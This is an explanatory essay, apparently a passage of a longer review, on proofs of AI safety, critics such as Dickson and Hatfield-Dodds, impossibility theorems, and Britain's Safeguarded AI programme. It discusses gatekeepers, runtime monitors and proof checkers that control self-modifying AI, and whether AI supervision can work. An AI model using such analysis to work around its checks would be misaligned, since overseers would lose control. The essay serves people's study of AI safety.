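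### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause the software on NASA's Perseverance lander to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

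Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need a patient's exact starting state, and Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain.

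Omohundro answers that engineers should build systems that are easy to prove things about, instead of trying to prove things about the world as they find it. Chip designers already follow rules that keep their designs within what their models can handle. For a DNA synthesiser, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the machine would provably reject all others, so it would not need to determine whether a sequence is harmful.

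Such a machine seems feasible, since comparing a sequence with a list is simple. But it offers less than the 2023 proposal, because it relies on the board's judgement, whereas the design program in that proposal had to prove its products safe for humans. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before making anything new, and if the list included short fragments, somebody might join them into a dangerous sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something similarly limited, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

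Dickson also objects that nobody can check a proof about a physical device the way they can check a proof about code. Anyone can download lean-zip and run its proofs through Lean. A proof about a synthesiser applies to a particular machine only if the machine matches the design, so somebody has to inspect it, and inspect it again if anyone might have altered it. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to solve this problem, but Tegmark and Omohundro list among the unsolved challenges proving that a device detects every physically possible attack.

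In one of their two general replies to doubts about world models, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. This requires an accurate model of the world, so they conclude that accurate models must be possible. But a dangerous AI's model has to be right only about the plan it uses, while a safety proof needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might try. An AI could therefore have a model accurate enough to cause a disaster even if no one has a model accurate enough to rule one out.

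The other reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to criticise than hidden ones, but it supports a weaker claim than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson's comparison with structural engineering supports the opposite conclusion, because engineers use models to estimate how likely a structure is to fail, and they don't call these estimates proofs.

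AI progress has weakened Dickson's case in one respect. He doubted that AI would help much with formal models of the world before it was too late. AI has since made proofs about code far easier to produce, which removes one obstacle to guaranteed safe AI, but it has not produced comparable models of cells or societies.

### Models too wide to be useful

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that requiring a proof only moves the hard part of AI safety into the world model and the specification. He complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* range from a program that translates code between programming languages, where the specification is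 that both versions behave the same way, to a medical agent that diagnoses diseases, for which the world model would be a model of the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope to avoid predicting exactly what people will do. Their world model would give a set of things a person might do, and the verifier would check that the system is safe for every one of them. This works for a car near a pedestrian. Suppose the car can stop in two seconds and the pedestrian can run at up to 3 m/s in any direction. She covers at most 6 m before the car stops. If she is further than that from the car's path, the car can safely continue whichever way she runs.

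Nothing like a speed limit bounds what a chatbot's users can do, so the model would have to cover every way a person might react to an answer. Some people might do terrible things after reading almost anything. If the set of reactions in the model is wide enough to include theirs, no answer is provably safe, but a narrower set may leave out the person who would do harm. Hatfield-Dodds does not believe that anyone can find a set wide enough to be correct and narrow enough to be useful.

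*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. A chatbot would then not be responsible for harm its users would have caused anyway. But the verifier would still need to know how much an answer changes what people do.

Omohundro would avoid the problem by restricting what the AI can be asked. It would receive a formally stated problem and return a solution with a proof, and a simple gatekeeper would let the solution affect the world only if the proof were valid. The gatekeeper plays the same role as the runtime monitor in a car. This could work for designing a circuit or planning deliveries, but not for writing a letter that explains a diagnosis kindly, because nobody can state that problem formally. Hatfield-Dodds expects AI systems restricted this way to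 lose out to less restricted ones. Whether he is right depends largely on how much of the work people want from AI has a formal specification, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Supporters also recommend monitoring the system in use, but he argues that people would not need to do this if they really believed in the guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal when the model is wrong. In the drug example, if a blood test showed 3.5 mg per litre, the doctors would know that the patient's clearance was below the assumed range and could still stop the infusion.

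Some supporters of formal methods accept much of this criticism. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, one of them concedes that proofs do not show that the specification matches the world, and compares the overall defence to layers of Swiss cheese, which together protect better than any single layer because their holes are in different places.

### A theorem about questions an AI cannot answer

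Other critics claim to prove that safe general AI is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The theorem depends on how they define these words:

- A system is safe if it never gives a false answer. It may say "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
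- It is generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts Turing's argument about halting. Let $A$ be an AI that decides whether programs always stop, and assume for simplicity that $A$ always gives an answer. Turing's method yields a program $G$ that runs $A$ on $G$, loops forever if the answer is that $G$ always stops, and otherwise stops.

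If $A$ answered that $G$ stops, it would be wrong, so a safe $A$ never gives that answer. $G$ therefore stops. A human who assumes that $A$ is safe can prove this in a few lines, but $A$ can never give the correct answer, so it is not generally intelligent by the definition above. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to randomized AI systems, to planning problems, and to systems that report probabilities instead of firm answers.

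The theorem is correct but rules out very little. $A$ fails on a program built from $A$ itself, but it could still answer every other question that engineers care about, and a different AI could answer the question about $G$. People face the same limit, so by this standard they are not generally intelligent either. Suppose a program runs forever if a mathematician called Maria says it will stop, and stops otherwise. Maria can never truthfully say that it will stop, but a colleague who trusts her never to say anything false can prove that it will.

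"Safe" also has an unusual meaning here, which is that the AI never gives a false answer. A truthful AI is safe by this definition even if it explains how to make a virus, and a harmless AI is unsafe if it makes a mistake in arithmetic. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their result leaves room for other, more practical definitions.

### Theorems about an AI that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that no algorithm can certify the safety of general AI infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. He assumes that a general AI can run any program and keep rewriting itself. With unlimited inputs, the claim follows from Rice's theorem, but the theorem does not rule out a safety proof for a particular program.

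Real computers are finite, so he adds Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof represents a program's complete run as a finite grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. For any program, one can write a sentence that is true of some such grid exactly when the program stops. A general method for showing that a sentence is true in no finite structure would therefore also identify the programs that never stop, and no method can do that.

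This theorem concerns all finite structures at once, but a hospital needs to know only whether the particular machine it buys is safe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an algorithm can decide whether a fixed, finite system is safe, although it may take too long in the worst case. Engineers already face that problem when verifying ordinary software and neural networks, and they sometimes overcome it.

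His result about self-modification is more relevant to general AI. Suppose a rule $\Phi$ turns each version $x$ of an AI into its next version $\Phi(x)$. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every version now certified as safe, whether the next version will also be safe. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

That conclusion is too strong. The proof about the car's braking still holds however its network is retrained, because the monitor stays the same. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would extend this idea to programs that rewrite themselves. It would run a new version only if a checker had accepted a proof that the version is safe. If the original version is safe, every later one is too, by the same reasoning as for an invariant. The checker doesn't have to decide whether every possible version is safe, because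 it can reject any version without a valid proof, including some that are safe.

Gumbau Mezquita knows of these methods and regards them as sacrifices, because they limit how the AI may change. Part of the dispute is therefore whether an AI that may adopt only provably safe changes still counts as general. The theorem does show that this restriction would rule out some safe improvements, because nobody could find a proof that they are safe.

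He also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because any supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed supervision. This is plausible for a supervisor that has to understand everything the AI does, but it does not apply to a simple proof checker.

### What Britain's programme has produced

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director,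 writes that this demonstration was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

The programme changed direction in late 2025, when ARIA cancelled a plan to give £18 million to one organisation to develop AI that could write world models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA put the money into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs instead.

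ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as energy networks, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. The original plan depended on the possibility that the most dangerous AI would not become openly available, because a gatekeeper cannot protect people from an AI that users can run without one. ARIA now considers this hypothesis false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

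The results so far are mostly preparatory. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. Other teams are developing the tools, or studying how the people affected by a system could help decide what its specification should require. None of these teams has yet built a general AI with a safety guarantee, and the revised plan no longer promises one.

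The new focus fits the evidence better. In September 2026, ARIA invited more teams to build software for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and a separate team trying to break it. Security properties are often easy to state, and AI can now do much of the work of proving them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also recommends proofs for the computer systems on which developers train and run AI, though it ranks this only ninth in importance.

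*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, one of the projects ARIA funds. Researchers including teams at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland plan to build and verify the software that passes users' questions to a language model and returns the answers. Many customers share the same processors, so an error in this software could expose one customer's data to another or let an attacker shut the service down. The researchers don't need to know how the language model works to try to prove that neither can happen. The proof would not cover whether the model's answers are true or harmless.
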